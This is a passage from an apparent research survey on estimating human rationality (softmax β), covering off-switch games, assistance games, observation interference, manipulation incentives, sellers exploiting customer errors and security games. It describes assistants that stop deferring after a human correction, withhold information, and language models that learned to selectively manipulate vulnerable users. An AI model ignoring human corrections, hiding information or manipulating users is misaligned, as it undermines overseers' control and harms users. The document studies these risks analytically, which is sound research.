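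Kim and colleagues tested the method on 52 people guiding a figure across busy roads and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The possible planning depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps in the first task and 12 to 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds, in the second. On maps and traffic scenarios not used in training, the method's most probable action matched the person's 64.7% of the time in the first task and 71.8% in the second. The standard method, with a single policy and no limit on planning depth, matched 54.9% and 62.9% of the time. The inferred depths also correlated with self-reported anxiety and impulsivity.

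The improvement could come from the router's flexibility rather than from planning depth. The router learns from people's actions which of several policies to use in each state, and this could improve predictions whatever distinguished the policies. Policies with different depths differ because their estimates of later value are imperfect. If each estimate were exact, all the policies would have the same incentives, because a loss beyond the tenth step would already be part of the estimate. Beating the standard method also doesn't show that a varying depth explains the data better than a varying β would.

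Forgetting can also look like a low β. For example, a person might learn which of two buttons pays more for each of twenty pictures, but remember the answer only 60% of the time and otherwise guess. They would be right 80% of the time. If the better button always pays 1 unit more, the fitted β would be ln 4, or about 1.39, even though the person always picks the better button when they remember it.

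A short-sighted planner can produce the same number. Suppose in one situation out of five, the better action looks worse to someone who ignores later consequences. This person also chooses correctly 80% of the time, but always errs in the same situations. The table compares them with a true softmax chooser.

| | Softmax, β = 1.39 | Plans too few steps ahead | Forgets 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
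| Correct choices, rewards differ by 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Same choice when a situation returns | 68% | 100% | 68% |
| Correct choices after all rewards triple | 98% | 80% | 80% |
| Correct choices when all consequences are immediate | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Correct choices with a written reminder | 80% | 80% | 100% |

An observer who sees each situation once, at one level of reward, has only the first row and can't distinguish the three people. Repeating situations identifies the short-sighted planner, and raising the stakes separates softmax errors from forgetting. (The table assumes that higher stakes don't make people remember more or plan further ahead, which they might.)

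Another sign of short planning is that a person reliably chooses the worse action in some particular state, which no positive β(s) can explain.

These tests are easy to arrange with buttons and pictures, but much harder in the tasks used by Kim and colleagues, because the traffic keeps changing and a participant hardly ever meets the same situation twice. Researchers would have to build in the repetitions, for example by freezing the simulator at chosen moments and returning people to them later. They could also vary the delay before a collision affects the score, without changing the total effect. If people's choices changed once the delay exceeded their estimated planning depth, that would be good evidence for limited foresight, since a softmax chooser who considers every consequence would behave the same at any delay.

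## When an AI assistant acts on its estimate of a person's rationality

An AI assistant that consults a person before acting needs to estimate how reliable the person's answer will be. In the models below, the assistant has exactly the same goals as the person, but its estimate of β can still lead it to stop consulting the person or to withhold true information.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced the simplest such model in *The Off-Switch Game*. It is an assistance game, in which the assistant and the person receive the same reward but only the person knows what it is. The assistant is considering an action and has only a probability distribution over its reward, U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or defer by announcing the action and letting the person allow or stop it.

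Let p(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U. The advantage of deferring over the assistant's best alternative is

Δ = E[p(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0).

A perfectly rational person stops the action only if U is negative. Deferring then removes the bad outcomes and keeps all the good ones, so Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the assistant thinks the action could turn out either way, even if it is almost sure that the action is good. At the other extreme, where β = 0, the person's answer doesn't depend on U, so deferring yields half of E[U], which can't beat the better of the two alternatives.

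Between these extremes, a softmax person allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β · U)). (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues divide U by β instead, so in their paper β = 0 means perfect rationality.)

Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.8 on average. If the person judges correctly with probability q, deferring is worth

0.9 · q − 0.1 · (1 − q) = q − 0.1.

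Deferring is therefore better only if q is above 0.9, which requires β to be above ln 9, or about 2.20. With β = 1, the person is right 73% of the time and deferring is worth 0.63, so the assistant acts without asking. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the assistant defers exactly when it thinks the person is more likely to be right than the assistant is.

If the assistant is certain of U, any chance of human error makes deferring the worse choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has no uncertainty about its task and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

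For a normally distributed belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive

Δ = σ² · β · E[p(U) · (1 − p(U))] − |μ| · P(the person overrules the assistant's best guess).

The last term is what the assistant would lose if the person overruled it at random. The first is the benefit of the person's tendency to stop bad actions more often than good ones, and it grows with the assistant's uncertainty. If the assistant's belief is instead normal, with the same mean (0.8) and standard deviation (0.6) as in the example, β must reach about 4.4 before deferring is worthwhile, twice the earlier value. Most of the bad outcomes are now only slightly bad, so stopping them gains little, and a softmax person often misjudges actions whose value is close to 0.

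In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the average reward was highest when the robot was exactly as uncertain as its evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it defer more and get less reward, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

### Other beliefs and other errors

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumptions of a normal belief and a softmax person. They treat someone who errs as a rational player who has, on that occasion, the opposite utility function. With only two options this describes the same behaviour. Deferring then beats acting if

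P(bad) · average loss · P(person stops a bad action) > P(good) · average gain · P(person stops a good action).

The left side is the loss the person avoids by stopping bad actions, and the right side is the gain they give up by stopping good ones. According to Wängberg and colleagues, the assistant needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the person's accuracy on good actions and on bad ones.

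Those five numbers are enough only if the person's accuracy doesn't depend on how good or bad the action is, and under softmax it does. Suppose half of the good actions are worth 0.2, half are worth 1.8, and β = 2. The person allows 60% of the small ones and 97% of the large ones. Multiplying the average accuracy of 79% by the average gain of 1 gives 0.79, but the person secures an average of 0.94 because their mistakes fall mainly on the actions worth only 0.2. An assistant that used the averages would defer too rarely.

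In both papers, the assistant's belief about U is given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) has the assistant learn it. The person first sends a message made up of choices between pairs of options, with normally distributed noise. The assistant infers a utility function from these choices, then decides whether to carry out a new option, do nothing or defer. The main results still hold. If the person is rational and the assistant is uncertain, deferring is always optimal. If the person makes errors and the assistant is certain, deferring is never optimal. If the person makes errors and the assistant is uncertain, whether deferring is optimal depends on the amounts of error and uncertainty.

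Answering questions takes time, and Benavoli and colleagues show that if each message carries a penalty, an assistant with no uncertainty won't defer even to a perfectly rational person. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which an assistant learned from 30 noisy choices. When it kept only the single most probable utility function, it never deferred. Three methods that kept a probability distribution all deferred in some cases, with small differences between them. The result for the single utility function illustrates the theorem more than it tests it, since an assistant without uncertainty can't gain anything by asking a fallible person.

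Benavoli and colleagues interpret a decision not to defer as disabling the off switch. This is a strong reading, because an assistant can decide not to defer and still leave the person able to switch it off, as when it sends a routine email without asking.

### When disagreement looks like incompetence

In these analyses, the assistant cannot revise its estimate of the person's rationality. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that the person answers at random and a 90% probability that β = 5. Someone with β = 5 judges the ±1 action correctly 99.3% of the time, so the expected accuracy is 94%. This is above the 90% threshold, so the assistant defers, and the person says stop.

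A person who answers at random says stop half the time. A person with β = 5 says it 10.5% of the time, nearly always because the action is bad. By Bayes' rule, hearing "stop" raises the probability that the person answers at random to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095), or 35%. The person's expected accuracy on the next similar action is then only 82%, so the assistant acts without asking.

The assistant does this even though, after the stop, it estimates a 65% chance that the action was bad and the person was right to stop it. If the person really has β = 5, the stop is correct 94% of the time.

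The table shows how the belief depends on the person's answers to a series of such questions. Their order makes no difference.

| Answers so far | Probability that the person is random | Expected accuracy | Does the assistant defer next time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 94% | Yes |
| One stop | 35% | 82% | No |
| One stop, one approval | 23% | 88% | No |
| One stop, two approvals | 14% | 92% | Yes |
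| Two stops | 71% | 64% | No |

Two approvals would restore the assistant's trust, but it never sees them because it has stopped asking. A person with β = 5 has a 20% chance of saying stop in one of the first two decisions, and a stop in either is enough to end the consultation. An assistant that expected hundreds of similar decisions would do better to keep asking for a while, because each question loses about 0.08 units at first but may show that the person is reliable. The original off-switch game has only one decision, so there are no later decisions in which the assistant could use what it learned.

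A person might stop the assistant because its action is bad or because the person is unreliable. Joint inference weighs these explanations using the assistant's prior beliefs, so the surer the assistant is that its action is good, the more it attributes the stop to the person's unreliability. If it had been 99% sure that the action was good, a stop would have raised its probability that the person chooses at random from 10% to 77%.

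An assistant that doubts only the person's competence will therefore stop deferring sooner than one that applies the same doubt to its own. Suppose the assistant assigns a 10% probability to its own forecasts being no better than coin tosses, and otherwise expects them to be right 94.4% of the time, so its overall expected accuracy is again 90%. After the stop, its expected accuracy falls to 79%, while the person's falls to 82% as before, so it continues to defer.

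The problem is worse when the assistant's candidate rewards don't include the true one. Every correction then looks like a mistake, as people who walked round the coffee spill looked irrational to Fisac and colleagues' drone. Carey and Everitt (2023) note in *Human Control* that agents in assistance games may ignore the instructions of a person who is less rational or whose preferences they have misjudged from the start. In the second case, the agent ignores the person when they most need to correct an important error.

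People can also look irrational because they have no settled preference, a point Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon make in a second paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). A labeller who finds two answers incomparable but has to choose between them may pick one today and the other tomorrow, which looks like a low β. An assistant that uses that estimate to decide when to defer will defer less on the questions where the person is most torn.

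As a remedy, Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction lexical priority, which means that no amount of reward from the task can outweigh it. The assistant then stops however low its estimate of the person's rationality, β, is. One drawback is that it must stop even when a toddler gives the instruction. Another is that lexical priority doesn't require the assistant to ask before acting, so the person has to notice the problem in time to stop it.

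### Trust that depends on the state

If the assistant uses a single rationality parameter β for a person, then when the person stops it over dinner plans, it also trusts their medical decisions less. If it instead learns state-dependent rationality, β(s), it loses trust only in the states where the disagreement happened. But it then has to learn each β(s) from fewer choices, and it has the fewest in rare situations, some of which matter most.

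In a rare situation, an action might gain 1 unit with probability 0.99 and lose 20 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.79. Deferring to someone with β = 5 has an expected value of 0.98, because they almost never miss a loss that large, so an assistant with the same prior as before defers. If the person says stop, the assistant obeys, because the stop greatly raises its estimate of the probability of a large loss. But the stop also raises its belief that the person is random to 77%, so next time it acts without deferring.

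If the person has β = 5, such a stop would be right 60% of the time, and each correct stop prevents a loss of 20. Three earlier approvals in the same kind of situation would have been enough to preserve the assistant's trust in the person. In a state that occurs daily, the person gives that many approvals within a week. In an emergency, the assistant may have no record of earlier approvals, so its estimate of the person's rationality depends almost entirely on the first disagreement.

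The assistant could borrow evidence from similar states, for instance by assuming that someone who is reliable about medicines is also reliable about symptoms. This protects people with a good record in similar states, but it also lets poor choices in one state lower the assistant's estimate of their rationality in others. A prior that strongly favours competence in high-stakes states would protect people too, though that trust would be assumed rather than learned from their choices.

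### Withholding true information

An assistant can also respond to a low β by changing what the person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies this in settings where the person and the assistant may each see only part of the situation. An action interferes with the person's observations if another action would have the same effect on the world but give the person more information.

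An assistant that shares the person's goals may change what the person sees for reasons unrelated to irrationality. It may remove software versions from a list because it knows they won't work with the person's other programs and has no other way to tell them. It may also make two similar computers look different to find out which type the person prefers. Emmons and colleagues prove that unlimited, free communication in both directions removes the need for either. Those proofs assume that the person plays optimally, so they don't cover the further incentive to interfere that softmax choice creates.

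In their example, a person must run a command with one of two flags. One flag is worth 0, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. Either flag may be the better one. The assistant can show the full manual page, which gives both values, or a summary, which says only which flag is better. A person who reads the summary knows that the better flag is worth 4 on average. The results for β = 1 are as follows.

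| | Full page | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the better flag when it is worth 1 | 73% | 98% |
| Chooses the better flag when it is worth 7 | 99.9% | 98% |
| Average reward | 3.86 | 3.93 |

The summary leads to better results on average because it hides when little is at stake. A person who knows that the difference is only 1 chooses carelessly, but one who expects a difference of 4 chooses carefully. The mistakes this prevents when the difference is 1 outweigh the few it adds when the difference is 7, so an optimal assistant withholds the page. Emmons and colleagues prove that, for any positive β, there is some game in which the best assistant must interfere with what the person observes.

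In this example, the full page is better if β is below about 0.77. At β = 0.5, the full page earns 3.71 and the summary earns 3.52, because the person now chooses less reliably even when the difference is large, and seeing its full size helps. More generally, revealing small variations in a difference d raises the average reward if β · d is below 2.40 and lowers it if β · d is above 2.40. The assistant therefore has an incentive to hide such variations from people who already choose fairly well.

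In the example from Emmons and colleagues, the person makes more errors with the full manual page only because they learn that the stakes can be low. Emmons and colleagues attribute the errors to a long page being easier to misread, which is plausible, but their formula doesn't include length or difficulty.

Whether the summary helps also depends on what β represents. The comparison above counts only the reward from the flag. If β reflects the effort of thinking, as in Ortega and Braun's model, a person who is careless about a difference of 1 is sensibly saving effort. Subtracting the information cost gives a net reward of 3.46 for the full page and 3.33 for the summary. Under this interpretation, more information never makes a softmax person worse off, and the assistant has tricked them into working too hard on a trivial choice. Both interpretations predict the same choices, so the assistant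 can't tell from behaviour which is right.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two attributes, both random numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees one attribute of every product, and the assistant sees the other attribute of two products. The assistant can hide products, which in this simulation also prevents the person from choosing them. At β = 0.01, the assistant did best by hiding four products and so making the choice itself. This averages about 1.21, compared with 1.00 for a random choice. But a perfectly consistent person with nothing hidden would average 1.33, so an assistant that seriously underestimated β would take over from someone who chooses better than it does. At higher values of β, hiding products could still pass on what the assistant knew, but hiding too many kept the person from using what they knew.

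### Help or manipulation

Emmons and colleagues say "interference" instead of "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. Someone who knows that the assistant always shows the summary will correctly conclude that the better flag is worth 4 on average. But that is a lot to expect a user to know. A person who thinks they are reading the whole manual may conclude that nobody knows how much the flags differ.

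It seems reasonable to call the summary help if the person knows it leaves something out, has agreed to receive summaries and can open the full page at any time. If it works only because they don't know anything is missing, it is closer to manipulation, even if they end up with a better flag. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. An assistant that only maximises predicted reward has a reason to resist this, because a person with β = 1 who always opens the full page loses 0.07 units per choice. Developers would have to require the override separately.

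Carey and Everitt's conditions for human control protect people's ability to shut an agent down, but still allow some manipulation. They require the agent to shut down when asked, to ensure that the person asks whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and to avoid making itself so indispensable that shutting it down does harm. According to Carey and Everitt, an agent that meets these conditions can't avoid shutdown by threatening people or withholding information. But it can still influence their moods, their preferences and their instructions about other things, provided that it does enough good to make continuing worthwhile. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

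### An assistant that can change what it learns

An assistant that can influence a person's behaviour can also influence the evidence from which it learns what they want. Armstrong develops this objection in *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an early form of the assistance game). In his example, the assistant can use its first action to manipulate the person, such as by tricking or drugging them. If it does, the person will behave as if pursuing a new reward. Otherwise they will pursue their original one.

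For example, suppose a person wants to write a novel, and the assistant's best help is worth 2 units. The assistant could instead get them addicted to a video game and then easily provide 10 units of what they now pursue. It can predict their behaviour perfectly in both cases but doesn't know what they really want.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate a bias from a goal. The assistant would therefore need an assumption about which influences are illegitimate before it could treat the addiction as a bias and the novel as the true goal. The problem wouldn't arise if the assistant could already recognise every manipulative action.

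Alternatively, the assistant could infer a compound reward, in which the person wants to play if addicted and to write if not. On this view, the assistant only learns the person's reward and never changes it. In practice, it chooses between the two goals and prefers the one that is easier to satisfy.

The scale ambiguity also makes the comparison between 2 and 10 units unreliable. Dividing the game's rewards by ten would make the novel the better choice. Assuming the same β in both cases would fix the units but introduce a bias. An addict picks the game almost every time, so the log-odds are large, and an assistant that holds β at 1 will infer a very strong preference for the game.

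Armstrong considers adjusting the assistant's prior so that both goals have about the same value and the assistant gains nothing from manipulation. But it is hard to identify which rewards are compound, because with suitable definitions the original goals can look like the compound ones. A preference for simple explanations may not help either. Someone whom the assistant has forcibly injected with heroin is easy to describe as maximising a drug's effect, and that description is much simpler than a description of a real person. He also suggests that people might use their first action to say which goal they endorse, but they would have to know about the possible manipulation and have a way to express themselves.

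In one of two substantive replies to the post, a commenter doubts that the standard assistance game can represent manipulation. Both players can see the game's state, but the person's goals are hidden from the assistant, so the model would need another hidden state for the person's mind and a rule for how actions change it. This would make the model more realistic, but the assistant would still have to decide which version of the person's mind to serve.

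The other reply is that these failings are minor, because an AI system can hardly be expected to work out what people want if they are irrational or don't know themselves. Armstrong answers that the problem is fundamental. His case is stronger here because his objection doesn't depend on people being confused. The novelist may know exactly what they want and still be vulnerable to addiction. But the commenter is right to ask whether any alternative handles this better, because every method that learns from behaviour can run into the same problem.

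The incentive to manipulate also depends on how accurately the assistant models people. The assistant has this incentive when it can predict how manipulation will change a person's behaviour but treats whatever the person does afterwards as evidence of what they want. If it wrongly models people as always acting on one fixed reward, it expects no benefit from manipulation, though it may still mislead itself by accident. It also has no reason to manipulate if it predicts the change in behaviour and correctly treats it as a bias.

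### Steering people towards states where they choose well

An assistant that knows β(s) could try to change the person's situation instead of their goals. Lerner proposes that when the objective is unknown, an assistant could "steer the state towards the human's expertise." He lists this as future work and has not tested it.

The off-switch example shows why waiting to ask might work. Suppose a person has β = 1 in the evening and β = 5 in the morning. In the evening, the assistant's best option is to act without asking, which is worth 0.80. Waiting until morning and asking is worth 0.89. Waiting is therefore better if the delay loses less than 0.09 units, and it also leaves the decision with the person. The morning answer is also stronger evidence about what the person wants, which will help with later decisions.

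The assistant needs to know β(s), but choices alone don't reveal it. The choices of the driver on the icy bridge fit both a low β with scrapes that matter a lot to her and a high β with scrapes that barely matter. A dry detour that takes 1 unit's worth of time is barely worthwhile in the first case, where she loses an average of 1.08 units per crossing from sliding, and a waste in the second, where she loses 0.13. If the assistant assumes the first case when the second is true, it may keep sending her on the detour to prevent scrapes she barely minds.

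Steering may also conflict with what the person is trying to do. Someone learning to drive on ice wants to be there because they are still bad at it. Lerner's β(s) describes how well a person chooses in each state but not how practice changes that, so an assistant that relied on it would treat the learner's mistakes only as something to avoid. It would keep choosing the dry road, and the learner would never improve on ice. As with the manual page, much depends on whether the person knows about the steering and can refuse it.

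## Exploiting an estimated rationality parameter, and being deceived about it

A seller that earns more from some products than from others can profit from its customers' mistakes. Suppose a buyer chooses between two items, and the seller gains 1 unit whenever the buyer picks the one that is worth 1 unit less to the buyer. A softmax buyer with β = 3 picks the worse item 4.7% of the time, and one with β = 0.5 picks it 38% of the time. The seller therefore gains an average of 0.05 units per sale from the first buyer and 0.38 from the second, and each buyer loses as much as the seller gains.

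A seller that knows the buyer's β(s) therefore has a reason to move the buyer into a state where β is low. It can add a countdown, make the offer late in the evening, or describe the items in ways that make them hard to compare. Each is worthwhile if it takes less than 0.33 units per sale to arrange. A helpful assistant with the same knowledge might instead wait until morning to ask a tired person a question.

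Lowering β can't make the buyer do worse than chance, which is 50% with two items, but the seller can also add more bad items. If there are nine different bad items next to the good one, and the buyer treats them as separate options, the buyer picks a bad one 31% of the time at β = 3 and 85% of the time at β = 0.5.

The seller may also choose how bad the worse item is. Suppose it is worth d less to the buyer than the better item, and the seller gains d from selling it. The seller's average profit is then d / (1 + exp(β · d)), which reaches its maximum of 0.28/β when β · d = 1.28. The most the seller can earn from mistakes is therefore 0.09 units per sale at β = 3 and 0.56 at β = 0.5. The buyer picks the worse item 22% of the time in both cases, so a regulator who only counted mistakes would see no difference, even though each mistake loses the buyer 0.43 units in the first case and 2.56 in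 the second.

### What the seller needs to know

To help someone, an assistant often has to separate β from the strength of their preferences. The seller doesn't, because its profit depends only on how often buyers pick the profitable item. It can show some buyers a countdown and others none, and keep the countdown if sales of that item rise. The countdown may have made buyers less consistent, or it may have made them care less about the difference between the items. Only the first clearly harms them, but the seller profits equally from both, so the difficulty of telling them apart gives buyers little protection.

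It matters more whether the seller knows which buyers want which item. Suppose half the buyers prefer the profitable item by 1 unit and the other half prefer the alternative by 1 unit. Lowering everyone's β from 3 to 0.5 leaves sales of the profitable item at 50%, because the seller loses as many willing buyers as it gains reluctant ones. If the seller can tell the two groups apart and rushes only the reluctant buyers, so that only their β falls to 0.5, sales rise to 67%.

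The seller also has to consider whether buyers will come back. If the countdown drives away one customer in twenty for good, it stops being profitable once a customer's future purchases are worth more than 6.6 units to the seller. Repeat business protects buyers only if they notice the mistakes and have somewhere else to go.

### Removing the incentive

An AI system that runs the shop could learn to use the countdown without anyone intending it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. Researchers can find such incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, a graph that links the system's decisions, the parts of the world those decisions affect, and the reward. The system has an incentive to control a person's state if a path runs from its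 decisions through that state to its reward. In the shop, the path runs from the countdown through the buyer's state and choice to the profit.

Designers can break this path by restricting what the system does, for instance by barring it from adding countdowns or choosing the time of an offer. They can also change the reward so that the system earns the same from both items and gains nothing from a mistake. A right of return can have a similar effect. If buyers return 80% of the items they picked by mistake, and each return costs the seller 0.25 units in handling, the average profit from a mistake falls to zero.

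Carroll and colleagues also discuss hiding the incentive from the system by having it plan with a deliberately inaccurate model, in which its actions don't affect certain parts of the person's state. The shop's system would then predict sales as if every buyer chose with their usual β, so it would predict that a countdown has no effect. It might still rush people by accident, but it would have no incentive to.

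Limiting how far ahead a system plans removes some opportunities for manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender system can't make someone addicted in a single step. But a countdown works within one visit, so a short planning horizon wouldn't prevent it.

A system may fail to act on an incentive to manipulate people, perhaps because it has had too little training. It may also manipulate people without an incentive, because it has learned from text in which people manipulate each other. Carroll and colleagues suggest looking at whether a system adapts its behaviour to maintain its influence. In the shop, researchers could retrain the system with simulated buyers who ignore countdowns. If the system drops the countdown and finds another way to hurry buyers, that is evidence of a systematic pattern.

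A ban on lowering β would not stop a seller from waiting until the buyer is tired anyway, which earns the same profit without changing the buyer's state. Preventing this requires a rule about when the seller may make offers, or a reward that doesn't rise with the buyer's mistakes.

### Systems that steered choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) showed that a trained system can steer people in simple laboratory tasks. They trained one neural network to predict people's choices and a second system to influence the predicted choices, then tested the second system on new participants. In one task, people chose repeatedly between two options while the system decided when each would give a reward. It had to assign both options the same number of rewards, but it still got people to choose its target option about 70% of the time.

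The system must have used the timing of the rewards to influence what people learned about the options. A lower β can't explain this result, because it would only bring an uneven split closer to even, and people who saw the two options as equally good would choose each half the time whatever their β.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. The models were selective, like the seller who rushes only the reluctant buyers, which makes the behaviour hard to find by checking a random sample of conversations. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't measure how often real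 users would be deceived.

Neither study estimated β, but both show that a system can find ways to influence choices to its advantage without doing so. To show that a system had lowered someone's β, researchers would have to compare choices at several known reward differences. A lower β shrinks all the log-odds towards zero by the same factor, whereas a push towards one option adds to that option's log-odds even when the alternatives are equally good.

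The 2018 paper *The Impact of Humanoid Affect Expression on Human Behavior* comes closer to such a measurement. It fits a separate β to each person who plays a game with a humanoid robot and has to choose between guarded gates. The guards' strategy stays constant, so researchers can compare how consistently different people choose. The method comes from security research, where the stated aim is to estimate an opponent's β in order to exploit it.

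### Quantal response and security games

When people affect one another's outcomes, the reward of an action depends on what the others do. Quantal response, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, applies the softmax rule to each action's expected reward given the others' behaviour. (Papers on the subject usually write β as λ.) If all the players respond to one another in this way, they are in a quantal response equilibrium. As β grows, this equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy.

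Security researchers often use a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before responding. The leader might be an airport police force that assigns guards at random, and the follower might be an attacker who has watched long enough to know how often each terminal is guarded. The attacker's choice follows softmax, and the defender computes the best strategy against an attacker who chooses this way.

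Suppose one guard protects a large store with goods worth 4 units and a small store with goods worth 1 unit. A thief tries one store and takes everything if the guard is at the other. If the guard spends 80% of the time at the large store, the average loss is 0.8 units whichever store the thief tries. A guard who knows the thief's β can reduce the average loss below 0.8.

| Thief's β | Best share of time at the large store | Average loss to this thief | Average loss if the thief is really perfectly rational |
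|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 93% | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 83% | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Infinite | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A careless thief still tries the large store too often even when the guard is nearly always at that store. The guard benefits from these mistakes by leaving the small store exposed, but loses more than 0.8 if the thief doesn't make them. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) also notes that a defender can do better against an attacker with a very low β, who chooses almost at random, than against a perfectly rational one.

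Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, tested this approach on people. Their online game has three guards and eight gates, modelled on the eight terminals at Los Angeles airport. A player sees how likely each gate is to be guarded, the reward for opening it if it is unguarded and the penalty if it is guarded, then picks one gate.

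To estimate β, the researchers had 80 people play 35 versions of the game. Because the payoffs were known, as in a calibration test, they could use maximum likelihood, which gave an estimate of 0.55 per point. At that value, a player choosing between two gates whose expected payoffs differ by one point picks the better one 63% of the time. Data from an earlier experiment gave a β of 0.76.

Yang and colleagues then recruited new players and paid them a cent for every point they won. They tested ten guarding strategies on seven sets of payoffs, with at least 80 people facing each combination. On six of the seven sets, the strategy based on β = 0.55 did significantly better than one that assumed a perfectly rational attacker. It also beat the previous best method, which assumes the attacker may choose any nearly optimal target, on five sets. The strategy based on β = 0.76 performed about as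 well, so a moderate error in β did little harm here.

Only about a third of the players chose the gate with the highest expected payoff. Softmax also predicts that gate as the most likely choice, so its advantage came from predicting how often players would choose the other gates. Guards can then cover a gate that few people try if an attack there would be very damaging.

However, the model did not account for players' systematic bias toward the least guarded gate, even when it was a poor choice. When the researchers added a term for this bias, the new strategy beat the plain softmax strategies on two of four further sets of payoffs. In both, a successful attack on the gate that the plain strategies guarded least would hurt the defender badly, and more than 10% of players chose that gate. Nobody chose it when the new strategy guarded it better. On the other two sets, an attack on the least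 guarded gate did little damage, and the strategies performed about equally.

The players were online workers pursuing payoffs that the researchers set, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers and conditions may differ. A real defender often has to guess what the attacker wants, and any error in that guess affects the estimate of β.

*Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016), a survey, describes two alternatives. One replaces expected payoff with a subjective utility, which can give more weight to whatever attackers notice most. The other, MATCH, limits how much the defender can lose when an attacker departs from the best choice, without modelling human behaviour. This protects the defender from the effects of a wrong model, but gives up some of the gain from an attacker's mistakes.

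### What an opponent's mistakes reveal

A leader needs to know the follower's payoffs as well as β to compute the best strategy, as *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) points out. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) shows that noisy behaviour can make the payoffs much easier to learn.

A perfectly rational follower reveals which action is best for it, but not by how much. To find out, the leader must keep changing its strategy until the follower switches actions, and in the worst case the number of trials grows exponentially with the size of the game. If the follower chooses by softmax, the leader can work out the difference in payoff between two actions from the log-odds of the follower choosing one over the other.

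Suppose the leader has m possible actions and can see the follower's exact choice probabilities. Wu and colleagues prove that observing the response to m suitably different strategies is then enough to recover every payoff difference that affects the follower's behaviour. If the leader sees only one choice at a time, the number of observations it needs is proportional to

m · log(m · n/δ) / (ρ · ε²),

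where n is the number of actions the follower has, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and ε is the acceptable error in β times the payoffs. The smallest probability with which the follower takes any action is ρ. As β rises, some mistakes become very rare, ρ falls and the leader has to watch for longer.

In one of the paper's examples, the follower gets 1 from one action and 0.9 from another, whatever the leader does. A perfectly rational follower always takes the first action, so the leader does best to choose its own second option, which then earns 1.1 instead of 0.9. But if the follower takes the worse action, the leader's second option loses 99, while its first gains 100. With β = 7.6, a value that Wu and colleagues cite from experiments on people, the follower takes the worse action 32% of the time. The leader's second option then loses about 31 on average, while its first gains about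 32. The second option is better on average only if β is above about 69.

Wu and colleagues assume that the leader already knows β, and cite experiments that put it between 4 and 16 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. (Yang and colleagues estimated 0.55 with payoffs from −10 to 10, which becomes 11 when those payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.) A wrong β rescales the inferred payoffs, but this doesn't change the best strategy against the same follower. The error matters if the follower's β changes, for example when the leader learns the payoffs from people choosing at leisure and then uses them to predict people in a hurry.

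The researchers tested their method only on simulated games because they couldn't get the sensitive data from real security work. One set of tests used ten million choices, far more than any one person would make, though a large online platform might collect that many from its users. Errors shrank more slowly at low β, where random choice obscures the payoff differences. At high β, the method worked better if the leader tried new strategies whenever the follower kept giving the same answer, but even this version got worse as the follower approached perfect rationality.

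Noise can also reveal information in groups of cooperating people. In an example from Huang and colleagues, each expert gets a private signal about a stock and advises buying or selling. Perfectly rational experts advise selling whether the signal is slightly bad or very bad, so combining their advice earns 0.50 on average, the same as following one of them. Following one expert with β = 2.5 earns only 0.43. But such experts recommend buying more often after a slightly bad signal than after a very bad one, so an observer who combines their advice optimally can earn 0.51.

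Everyone in a cooperative group benefits from this information. In the shop, the seller profits immediately from the buyer's mistakes and can also use them as evidence of how much the buyer would give up for each item.

### Feigning carelessness

Someone who knows that an observer is fitting β can make mistakes on purpose. Suppose the thief is perfectly rational but behaves as if β = 1 while the guard collects data. The guard then spends 93% of the time at the large store, and the thief can stop pretending and take an average of 0.93 units from the small one, instead of 0.80.

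Pretending reduces the thief's earnings during the learning period. If the guard divides the time equally between the stores during this period, trying the large store is worth 2 units on average and trying the small one 0.5. A thief with β = 1 picks the small one 18% of the time, which loses 0.27 units per theft on average. The thief therefore needs about two later thefts to make up for each feigned choice. A thief who had to pretend forever would earn only 0.71 units per theft once the guard had adapted, so in this game the deception benefits the thief only if the thief can eventually stop.

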